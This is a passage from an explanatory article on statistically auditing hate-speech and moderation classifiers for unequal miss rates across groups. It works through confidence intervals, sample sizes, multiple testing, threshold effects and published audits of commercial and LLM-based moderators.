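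According to Harrison Dupré, they mainly complain that the systems take down posts that should stay up. That would be a gap in false positive rates. Such a gap gives some reason to suspect that the systems also miss more abuse in those languages, but only FNRs for each language could confirm this.

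## Telling a real gap from chance

Breaking results down by group reveals gaps that an average hides, but each rate is then based on fewer true cases. If a filter misses 4 of 20 hateful posts about a group, it might easily have missed 2 or 7 of another 20. An auditor has to work out how much of a gap chance could explain before drawing conclusions from it.

The sample size for an FNR is the number of true cases in the group, not the number of texts. If an audit covers 10,000 posts about a group and 2% are hateful, the FNR is based on about 200 posts.

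### How far a rate can stray

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The textbook version, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small groups. If the filter misses nothing, for example, that interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

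Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed FNR, $n$ is the number of true cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 4 misses in 20, the formula gives (0.296 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 8% to 42%.

| Misses | True cases | FNR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 40 | 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 90 (group A) | 900 | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| 40 (group B) | 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |

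Ten times as many true cases make the interval about a third as wide. In the first row, a filter that caught all 20 posts could still have an FNR of 16%. The formula assumes that every true case counts once. If annotators check only a sample of the unflagged texts, and each miss they find represents 99 others, the interval has to reflect the few misses they found.

### How many true cases an audit needs

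Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Auditors usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of true cases needed in each group is then approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two FNRs and $\bar{p}$ is their average. For 10% and 20%, this gives (1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.5)² / 0.01, or 199.

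| FNRs to tell apart | True cases per group | Random texts per group, if 2% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 | 3,100 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 9,950 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 | 34,300 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 | 192,050 |

The last column counts only texts about the group. If the group accounts for 1% of texts and the auditor samples from all texts at random, the total grows another hundredfold, as *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out. Telling 10% from 20% would then take nearly a million texts. The auditor can avoid most of that increase by sampling each group separately or by sampling more heavily where true cases are likely.

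Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, include the base rate in the formula by dividing the variance of each group's FNR by the share of true cases in that group. Their example is a model that predicts from American census data whether someone earns over $50,000. It missed 21% of the high earners among White people and 32% among Black people. Detecting that 11-point gap takes about 1,379 people. Comparing the shares of each group that the model labels as high earners takes only 855, because that comparison uses everyone in the sample, not just the true high earners.

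Equal samples from the two groups aren't always the most efficient. Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the sample in proportion to the standard deviations of the two groups' results. If the FNRs are 10% and 20% and the base rates are equal, about 57% of the texts should come from the group with the higher FNR.

### Choosing a test that fits the data

When the texts about the two groups are separate samples, Fisher's exact test is a safe choice. In its first trial, the invented filter missed 5 of 50 hateful posts about group A and 15 of 50 about group B. If the group made no difference, any 20 of the 100 posts would have been equally likely to be the misses. The test works out how often a random draw would split them at least as unevenly as 5 and 15. The answer, known as the p-value, is about 2.3%, which is below the conventional limit of 5%. (It is not the probability that the gap is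 due to chance. It is calculated on the assumption that there is no gap.)

Checking whether two groups' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference between their rates. Here the intervals run from 4% to 21% for A and from 19% to 44% for B, so they overlap even though the difference is significant.

Template tests need a paired test, because each sentence appears once for every group. Suppose an auditor writes 200 hateful sentences about A, then swaps in B:

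| | B's version caught | B's version missed |
|---|---|---|
| **A's version caught** | 166 | 14 |
| **A's version missed** | 2 | 18 |

The filter misses 20 of the sentences about A and 32 of those about B. McNemar's test leaves out the 184 sentences that had the same result in both versions and uses the other 16. The filter missed only the B version of 14 of these and only the A version of 2. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. Fisher's test would wrongly treat the 400 results as independent and give a p-value of about 0.10, so an auditor who relied on it would overlook the gap.

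Repeating the same names in many sentences can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an auditor puts each of 20 names into 32 sentences, and a masking tool always misses 4 of the names and never misses the others. Treating the 640 sentences as independent gives an interval of 17% to 23% for the miss rate. But the auditor tested only 20 names, and the interval for 4 misses in 20 is 8% to 42%. The 217 million sentences in the test by Mishra and colleagues likewise used only 123 names.

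The usual solution is to resample whole names, a version of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 20 names at random from the group's 20, allowing repeats, and keep every sentence belonging to each name drawn.
2. Do the same for the other group and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the conclusion should also apply to sentences the auditor didn't write, the auditor needs to resample the templates too. With real documents, the auditor needs to resample groups within which errors are likely to be correlated, such as all documents from the same patient or author.

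### When a test finds no gap

A non-significant result may mean that the gap is small or that the audit was too small to detect it. Readers can't tell which without knowing the smallest difference the comparison could have detected. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit procedure for clinical risk models, reports that difference for each comparison.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* for the share of each group that receives an unfavourable decision. The same calculation applies to misses if the auditor counts only true cases. When the overall miss rate is 30%, a group with ten true cases needs at least six misses to show a significant disadvantage. When the overall miss rate is 90%, a group with fewer than 35 true cases can't show a significant disadvantage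 even if the system misses all of them.

An auditor who wants to show that a gap is small has to test for that directly. The first step is to state a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, before seeing the results. The auditor then assumes that the gap is at least that large and checks whether the data rule it out. In practice, as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains, the system passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, with a 5% risk each.)

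| Misses, group A | Misses, group B | Gap | 90% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 2 points | −5.3 to 9.3 | Unresolved |
| 200 of 2,000 | 240 of 2,000 | 2 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | A real gap, within the tolerance |
| 100 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 5 points | 2.6 to 7.4 | A real gap, possibly above the tolerance |
| 200 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 10 points | 8.2 to 11.8 | A gap above the tolerance |

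The first two rows have the same FNRs. An ordinary significance test would find a significant gap in the second row but not in the first, even though only the second audit shows that the gap is small. The main argument for tolerances is that a test against a gap of exactly zero will flag almost any system if there is enough data, and none if there is too little.

Showing that a gap is small takes a large sample. Even if the filter misses exactly 10% of the posts about each group, an auditor needs about 617 true cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 percentage points.

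The burden of proof depends on which hypothesis the auditor starts from. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors start by assuming the gap is within the tolerance, so that rejecting this assumption means the model is unfair. A developer checking its own model may prefer to start by assuming the gap exceeds the tolerance, so that rejecting this assumption means the model is fair. The tolerance is itself a judgement, which Singh and colleagues suggest basing on the disparity that existed before the model came into use. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own software for deciding on healthcare coverage, also uses tolerance bands instead of p-values. A company that sets its own band has a reason to make it wide, so readers have reason to check how it was chosen.

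When a group is too small for any of this, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting it as unresolved, together with its size, its observed gap and the interval. The paper also suggests looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses. If a filter's training data contained no examples of a slur, there is reason for concern even if only six posts in the audit sample use the slur.

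### Testing many groups at once

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. In an audit that runs 20 independent tests where no gap exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but can detect more real gaps. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result above 5%.

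Both methods limit the chance of making even one false claim. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false claims among all claims. With $m$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and flags the results with the $k$ smallest p-values.

Suppose an audit of ten groups gives five p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and five more above 0.2. Without correction, the auditor would flag five groups at the 0.05 level. Holm's method flags only one, since 0.008 × 9 is 0.072, which is above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, since 0.019 is below 0.05 × 4/10 but 0.030 is above 0.05 × 5/10.

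The right standard of error control depends on what the auditor will do with the result. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying groups as adequately served from flagging groups for attention. Wrongly certifying a group leaves its members unprotected, so they apply a stricter standard to certification. A wrong flag mostly wastes an investigator's time, so limiting the share of false flags is enough. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines Benjamini-Hochberg with a tolerance so that a large audit doesn't flag every trivial gap.

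### Why the largest gap is usually too large

The gap between the highest and lowest measured FNRs tends to exaggerate the real gap, and correcting p-values doesn't fix this. The highest measured FNR often reflects bad luck as well as a high true rate, and the lowest often reflects good luck. If a filter's true FNR is 20% for each of ten groups, and the audit has 50 true cases per group, the largest measured gap will average about 17 points. With two groups of that size, it would average about 6.

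Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways of summarising differences between groups. These included the largest gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and the average distance from the mean, which is the normalised FNED when groups are of equal size. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. Every measure overestimated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor could therefore conclude that a filter is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true variation is the same.

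For one measure, the variance between groups, the correction is simple. Sampling noise adds a known amount on average, so the auditor subtracts it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g \left(\text{FNR}_g - \overline{\text{FNR}}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \frac{\text{FNR}_g(1-\text{FNR}_g)}{n_g}$$

$K$ is the number of groups, $\overline{\text{FNR}}$ is the plain average of their rates, and $n_g$ is each group's number of true cases. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. In the example of ten identical groups, noise alone adds a variance of about 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.0032 (a standard deviation of 5.7 points), and the subtraction removes it.

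The ordinary bootstrap gives unreliable intervals for this estimate because it resamples from the observed rates, which already contain noise, and so adds noise a second time. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues fixed this by subtracting roughly twice the noise within each bootstrap sample. In their four scenarios, the new intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time.

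The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from a 1994 US census dataset and compared its recall across five racial groups and eight age groups. Both sets of intervals excluded zero before the correction, which looked like firm evidence of unequal recall and therefore unequal FNRs, but included zero after it. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data, and the oldest age group 0.1%.

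An auditor who only wants to know whether the largest gap could be due to chance can use a permutation test, as KAISEN does. For FNRs, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the true cases thousands of times and records the largest gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. The comparison is fair because chance inflates the shuffled gaps in the same way as the real one.

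### An audit of 790 video clips

Kardelen Subasi and Jarosław Chudziak ran into most of these problems in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, published in November 2026. They audited MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. It combines the images with up to 64 word pieces of text, taken from the speech and from writing on the screen. The original processed data weren't available, so they rebuilt the system from its description. They then compared its results by language on 790 test clips:

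| Language | Harmful clips missed | FNR | Safe clips flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vietnamese** | 16 of 340 | 4.7% | 14 of 142 | 9.9% |
| **English** | 4 of 188 | 2.1% | 4 of 46 | 8.7% |
| **Not identified** | 0 of 62 | 0.0% | 2 of 12 | 16.7% |

None of the six pairwise comparisons was significant, even before Holm's correction. The 8-point gap in false positive rates depends on only 12 safe clips in an unidentified language, and the interval for the false positive rate on those clips runs from 5% to 45%. Subasi and Chudziak estimated by simulation that this comparison had about 11% power. Power would have reached 80% only if the classifier had flagged nearly half of those safe clips.

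The false negative rates are based on more clips but are still inconclusive. The classifier missed none of the 62 harmful clips in an unidentified language, yet the Wilson interval for that group's rate extends to 5.8%, above the measured rate for Vietnamese. Confirming a gap as large as the one between Vietnamese and English would take almost 780 harmful clips in each language.

Subasi and Chudziak then looked at earlier stages of the system, where they could use all 790 clips. They trained a simple model to guess a clip's language group from the classifier's internal representation of its text. It scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.30 when they shuffled the labels. It did no better than chance when it used the representation of the images. The text result is weak evidence of unfairness, since any system that processes Vietnamese and English text will probably represent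 them differently.

The classifier also received a smaller share of the text from Vietnamese clips than from English ones. The limit is 64 word pieces in every language, but Vietnamese text breaks into 6.9% more pieces per character. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip.

| Comparison of Vietnamese and English | p-value | After Holm's correction |
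|---|---|---|
| Word pieces per character | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Share of text kept | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Amount of text extracted | 0.18 | Not significant |
| Whether the limit cut any text | 0.21 | Not significant |

The second result is only narrowly significant, and only because Subasi and Chudziak corrected these four tests separately from the others. If they had corrected all 12 tests in the audit together, its p-value would have risen to about 0.15, though the difference in word pieces would have remained significant.

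They also removed one type of input at a time to find the source of the gaps. Removing the spoken or on-screen text didn't change the gaps. The gaps disappeared without the images, but only because the classifier then flagged every clip.

The audit therefore found that Vietnamese clips lose more text, but it didn't find that the loss changes any decision. Subasi and Chudziak could have tested this by retraining the classifier with a higher limit, but they didn't. The lost text may not matter, or it may cause extra misses that a sample of 790 clips is too small to reveal.

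### Groups that nobody listed in advance

Choosing the groups beforehand keeps the number of tests manageable but can miss the worst-served group, particularly when gaps cancel out across combinations of attributes. Automatic searches check those combinations. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) adapted a data-mining method that quickly lists every combination of attributes whose group is above a minimum size. They applied it to COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with a minimum of about 100 people per group.

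The tool gave low scores to 70% of the people who reoffended, which is its overall FNR. For White defendants over 45 charged with a misdemeanour, the FNR was 100%, and most of that difference came from age. A miss here benefits the defendant, so the tool treated this group leniently. Pastor and colleagues set their minimum group size by the number of people, but a search for misses should set it by the number of true cases.

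Pastor and colleagues contrast their method with Slice Finder, an earlier tool that stops dividing a group once it finds a large and significant difference. Stopping early saves time, but a group with a moderate gap may contain a smaller group with a much worse gap.

A search for badly served groups favours those whose false negative rates are high by chance in the data searched, so an ordinary p-value from the same data is weak evidence of a real gap. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data. The auditor searches one half for groups that seem badly served, then tests only those groups on the other half. This also gives a less biased estimate of each gap, but the estimate uses only half the true cases.

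If the list of groups is long but fixed, splitting isn't necessary. Cherian and Candès resample the whole dataset many times, rescale the errors so that tiny groups don't dominate, and record the largest error across all the groups each time. This gives a margin for every group, and in large samples all the bounds hold at once with the chosen probability. An auditor can look up any group without further correction. The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations aiming for 90%, all the bounds held in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 observations, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

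They also demonstrated flagging on COMPAS, this time with false positives. Among 6,781 defendants, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were wrong to 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the finer breakdown showed that this was mainly due to younger Black defendants.

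### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Small groups often resemble larger ones that share some of their attributes, so an auditor can use data from the larger groups to make the small groups' rates less noisy. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a sample of 5,000 hospital patients that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. An FNR for these six would use only those who returned to hospital within 30 days.

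The simplest way to borrow strength is to pull each group's rate towards the average, and to pull harder when the group is small:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(\text{FNR}_g - \text{average})$$

$\tau$ is the typical real difference between groups and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the group's own rate. Suppose the average FNR is 15% and $\tau$ is 5 points. A group with 8 misses in 20 has a measured FNR of 40%, and the formula moves it to about 19%. A group with 80 misses in 200 has the same measured FNR, but the formula moves it only to about 32%.

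Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. Their regression predicts each group's rate from its race, age, sex and other information such as previous hospital visits, then adjusts that prediction where the data are strong enough. It was much more accurate than calculating each rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

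Even this method detected no variation in FNRs between groups. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the sample was too small, and explicitly did not conclude that the groups had equal FNRs.

Borrowing strength makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can hide high miss rates for the groups that matter most in a fairness audit. If a filter really misses 40% of the abuse aimed at a small group, the formula will give a figure much closer to the average. An auditor should publish the raw counts beside the estimates.

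### Auditing while the data come in

A filter in use keeps producing new cases, and repeating the test each week until a significant result appears makes a false alarm more likely. Testing five times at the 5% level on accumulating data raises the overall risk of a false alarm to about 14%, and further tests raise it more.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check at any time. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the filter treats two groups differently. For FNRs, the bets concern pairs of true cases, one from each group. After each pair, the gambler's money changes by the factor

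$$1 + \lambda\,(\hat{Y}_A - \hat{Y}_B)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the filter caught the case and 0 if it missed it. The gambler has to choose the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.5, the money grows by half when the filter catches the case about A and misses the one about B. It halves in the reverse situation and otherwise stays the same.

If the two FNRs are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. An auditor can therefore stop and report a gap when the total reaches 20 dollars, however often they have looked. With FNRs of 10% and 40%, a constant stake of 0.5 would reach 20 dollars after roughly 30 pairs. Auditors don't know the rates, so the method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as results arrive, which takes longer. The method can also allow for a tolerated gap by subtracting it from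 each bet.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tried a different sequential test that can end in a pass, a fail or no decision. They allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points and audited two income models whose recall for men and women differed by 7.5 and 8.2 points, so both should have failed. With up to 3,362 true cases available, the audits reached no decision in 80% of runs for one model and 70% for the other. No run wrongly passed either model, although the method has no exact guarantee against such errors. A single test on all the cases gave the right answer every time, but the researchers had used those same cases to define the right answer.

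## Reading misses together with false alarms, thresholds and base rates

A filter that flags every post has an FNR of 0% for every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity even though it is useless. Low and equal FNRs are a good result only if the false positive rates (FPRs) are also tolerable.

*To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of models for hate speech moderation, includes one that labelled almost every comment in a dataset as hate. An audit that counted only misses would have ranked this model near the top. But it scored only 0.220 on macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on hateful and harmless comments, while labelling every comment harmless would have scored 0.431.

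### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured misses and false alarms in five commercial moderation services, using over five million queries sent between March and August 2024. These services score each text in categories such as "insult" or "threat". For each text, the researchers took the highest score among the categories that fitted the dataset's definition of hate or toxicity.

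They used four datasets. Civil Comments has long comments and HateXplain short posts, both mostly with explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the partly machine-written ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate speech, which works through stereotypes or irony instead of slurs. Each cell gives the FNR first and the FPR second:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
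|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| **Google** | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| **Microsoft** | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| **OpenAI** | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | unclear |
| **Perspective** | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

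Google's service has the lowest FNR of the five on Civil Comments, HateXplain and SBIC, but it also has the highest FPR on every dataset. About 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so a forum with the same mix would have 80 toxic and 920 harmless comments in every thousand. At the rates in the table, Google's service would miss one toxic comment and wrongly flag 537 harmless ones, while Perspective would miss 17 and wrongly flag 30. Few forums would choose Google's service for automatic removal, though it might suit one where a person has time to check every flag.

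(The missing cell is due to an inconsistency in the paper. It gives OpenAI an FNR of 33.2%, an FPR of 5.6% and an accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen. Half of the texts are hateful, so those two error rates would make the accuracy 80.6%. An FNR of about 54% would fit the printed accuracy, but the paper doesn't settle which figure is wrong.)

Error rates on a real forum would probably be higher, because for the overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts whose annotators all agreed, which removes many of the difficult ones. Perspective's AUC, the chance that it scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, was 0.97 on Civil Comments and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Its higher score on Civil Comments may be partly due to familiarity with the data, since Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, published that dataset.

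The services may have changed since 2024. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) retests several detectors and adds a newer OpenAI moderation model, but could not establish whether Google had updated the model behind Perspective in the meantime.

### Which groups the services failed

Hartmann and colleagues don't report an FNR for each group, but they found that most of the services frequently missed hate speech about disabled people on both ToxiGen and SBIC. Hate speech about Asian and Latino people also tended to go undetected, especially by Microsoft's service. They identify LGBTQIA+ people as another group that the services protect poorly against implicit hate.

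The false alarms partly affected different groups from the misses. The services tended to flag harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including slurs that group members used about themselves and replies that opposed hate speech. LGBTQIA+ people were therefore especially affected by both misses and false alarms.

Google's results for Jewish people show why false negative rates (FNRs) should be reported with false positive rates (FPRs). FNRs alone would make Jewish people look unusually well protected. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore missed at most 15 hateful texts, an FNR of at most 7.5%, but it also flagged at least 185 harmless ones, an FPR of at least 92.5%.

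To test whether the group terms themselves changed the scores, the researchers swapped terms, such as "Muslim" for "Christian" and "gay" for "straight", in 25,738 template pairs and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every sample and at every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people lowered it in most samples. These results fit the error rates, since higher scores make false alarms more likely and lower scores make misses more likely. But the effect was small for several groups, and only 31 of the pairs concerned disability, too few to explain the misses for that group.

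Two of the researchers also read 1,086 of the misses on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged that 7% to 12% of each service's misses weren't hate speech and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, so some of the FNRs in the table are too high.

### Moving the threshold

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, although its AUC was 0.83. It usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised the FPR above 1.2%. Hartmann and colleagues saw the same pattern at several services and suspect that poorly chosen thresholds caused part of the errors. Most of the providers gave customers little or no advice on setting thresholds.

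Twenty invented posts are enough to show what a threshold does to two groups:

| | Scores of hateful posts | Scores of harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.47 | 0.55, 0.38, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 |
| **Group B** | 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.02 |

The filter flags every post that scores above the threshold:

| Threshold | FNR, A | FNR, B | Gap in FNR | FPR, A | FPR, B |
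|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 20% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 100% | 20 points | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold can only add misses and remove false alarms, in both groups. The gap between the groups is less predictable. It is zero when the filter flags nearly everything, grows to 40 points, and shrinks again when the filter catches almost nothing. A vendor who wanted to advertise a small gap could simply pick a threshold near either end. An audit should therefore use the threshold the operator really uses, and report both rates at a few values on either side of it. (With a threshold of 0.3 for B alone, B's FNR would match the 20% that A has at 0.5, which is the idea behind one kind of repair.)

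### Measures that need no threshold

An auditor who doesn't know the operator's threshold can examine the scores directly. Borkan and colleagues proposed three versions of the AUC for this. Each one takes pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment and gives the share of pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher score. They differ in where the comments come from. "Background" means the comments outside the group, and the last column takes B as the group and A as the background:

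| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value warns of | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup AUC** | The group | The group | Confusion within the group | 0.88 |
| **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | False alarms about the group | 1.00 |
| **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Misses about the group | 0.76 |

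BNSP is the relevant metric for misses. A value of 0.76 means that in 6 of the 25 pairs, a hateful post about B scored below a harmless post about A. Any threshold low enough to catch all the hateful posts about B would also flag some harmless posts about A.

A high BNSP doesn't guarantee few misses, however. If every hateful post about B scored 0.4 and no harmless post scored above 0.3, BNSP would be a perfect 1.0, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all of them. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares toxic comments only with other toxic comments:

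$$\text{positive AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - \Pr(\text{background toxic comment scores higher than group toxic comment})$$

The measure is zero when the group's toxic comments and the background's are equally likely to score higher, and −0.5 when the group's always score lower. In the example, A's hateful post has the higher score in 21 of 25 pairs, so the value for B is 0.5 − 0.84 = −0.34. The measure is zero if the FNRs are equal at every threshold, but it can also be zero when they differ, because a gap at low thresholds can cancel an opposite gap at high ones. Borkan and colleagues note that none of their measures detects the difference when a group's scores are centred on the same values as the background's but more spread out.

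On real comments, Perspective had comparatively high BNSP values, and Borkan and colleagues concentrated on its false alarms. But the positive AEG tended to be below zero, meaning that toxic comments that mentioned a group usually scored lower than other toxic comments. Perspective would therefore have missed a larger share of them at some thresholds.

These measures replaced pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced with FNED. Pinned AUC mixes a group's comments with an equally large random sample of all comments, then calculates a single AUC for the mixture. Several of the same researchers later criticised it themselves. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that it is a weighted average of four comparisons:

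$$\text{pinned AUC} = w_1\,\text{AUC}_{\text{background}} + w_2\,\text{AUC}_{\text{subgroup}} + w_3\,\text{AUC}_{\text{BPSN}} + w_4\,\text{AUC}_{\text{BNSP}}$$

Each weight is that comparison's share of all the toxic–harmless pairs. For group B, using group A in place of the random sample, the four weights are equal. The result is (0.96 + 0.88 + 1.00 + 0.76) / 4 = 0.90, so averaging removes nearly all of the warning about misses.

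The weights also change with the mix of toxic and harmless comments. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a template test set, the unchanged classifier's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, wrongly suggesting that it had become fairer. Real comments are seldom balanced across groups, so comparing groups by pinned AUC is risky.

Hartmann and colleagues knew of this criticism but still used pinned AUC for their results by group, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group. Balancing prevents the distortion, but readers still can't tell from a low value which kind of error caused it. For texts about disabled people in ToxiGen, the values ran from 0.41 for Google to 0.93 for OpenAI, the highest that any service achieved for any group on that dataset. Even a service that ranks these texts so well will miss many of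 the hateful ones if most of their scores are below its threshold.

### Cut-offs that move with the group

The examples so far apply the same threshold to every post. A large language model asked whether a post is hateful has no threshold setting, and its standard may vary with the group the post is about. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems for such variation: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. The hateful sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, an insulting phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences.

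The systems scored identical text differently, with average scores ranging from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about Christians, the average was 0.59 from Perspective, 0.81 from OpenAI's moderation service and 0.97 from Mistral's. Scores were generally more consistent across systems for sexual orientation, race and gender than for education, class or interest groups.

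To estimate each general model's cut-off, the researchers collected a score and a yes-or-no verdict for every sentence. For each group, they fitted a curve to the verdicts and found the score at which "yes" became as likely as "no". Mistral Large had a cut-off of about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so a sentence with a score of 0.45 would usually count as hate speech if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had cut-offs of effectively zero for groups named by some of the worst slurs.

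Both moderation services had fixed cut-offs, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's. The fixed cut-offs didn't make them even-handed, because they scored the same sentence differently depending on the group. Conversely, in the general models, a low cut-off protects a group only if the group's scores aren't correspondingly low. An auditor should therefore calculate FNRs from the final verdicts, then use the scores to investigate any gap.

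The cut-offs also only describe how two answers relate, and nobody has shown that the models work by comparing a score with a limit. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its cut-offs for the groups those slurs refer to doubtful. Some disagreements are about what should count as a true case. Positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.03 with OpenAI's. When a sentence praised Black people but named them with a slur, average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's service. Those low scores are misses only if the auditor defines the slur alone as hateful.

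The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that major platforms use or are considering systems like these, although the platforms don't disclose which. Newer models have replaced several of the seven, so the individual cut-offs are out of date. The method still works on any model that outputs both a score and a verdict.

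### Why the rates cannot all be equal

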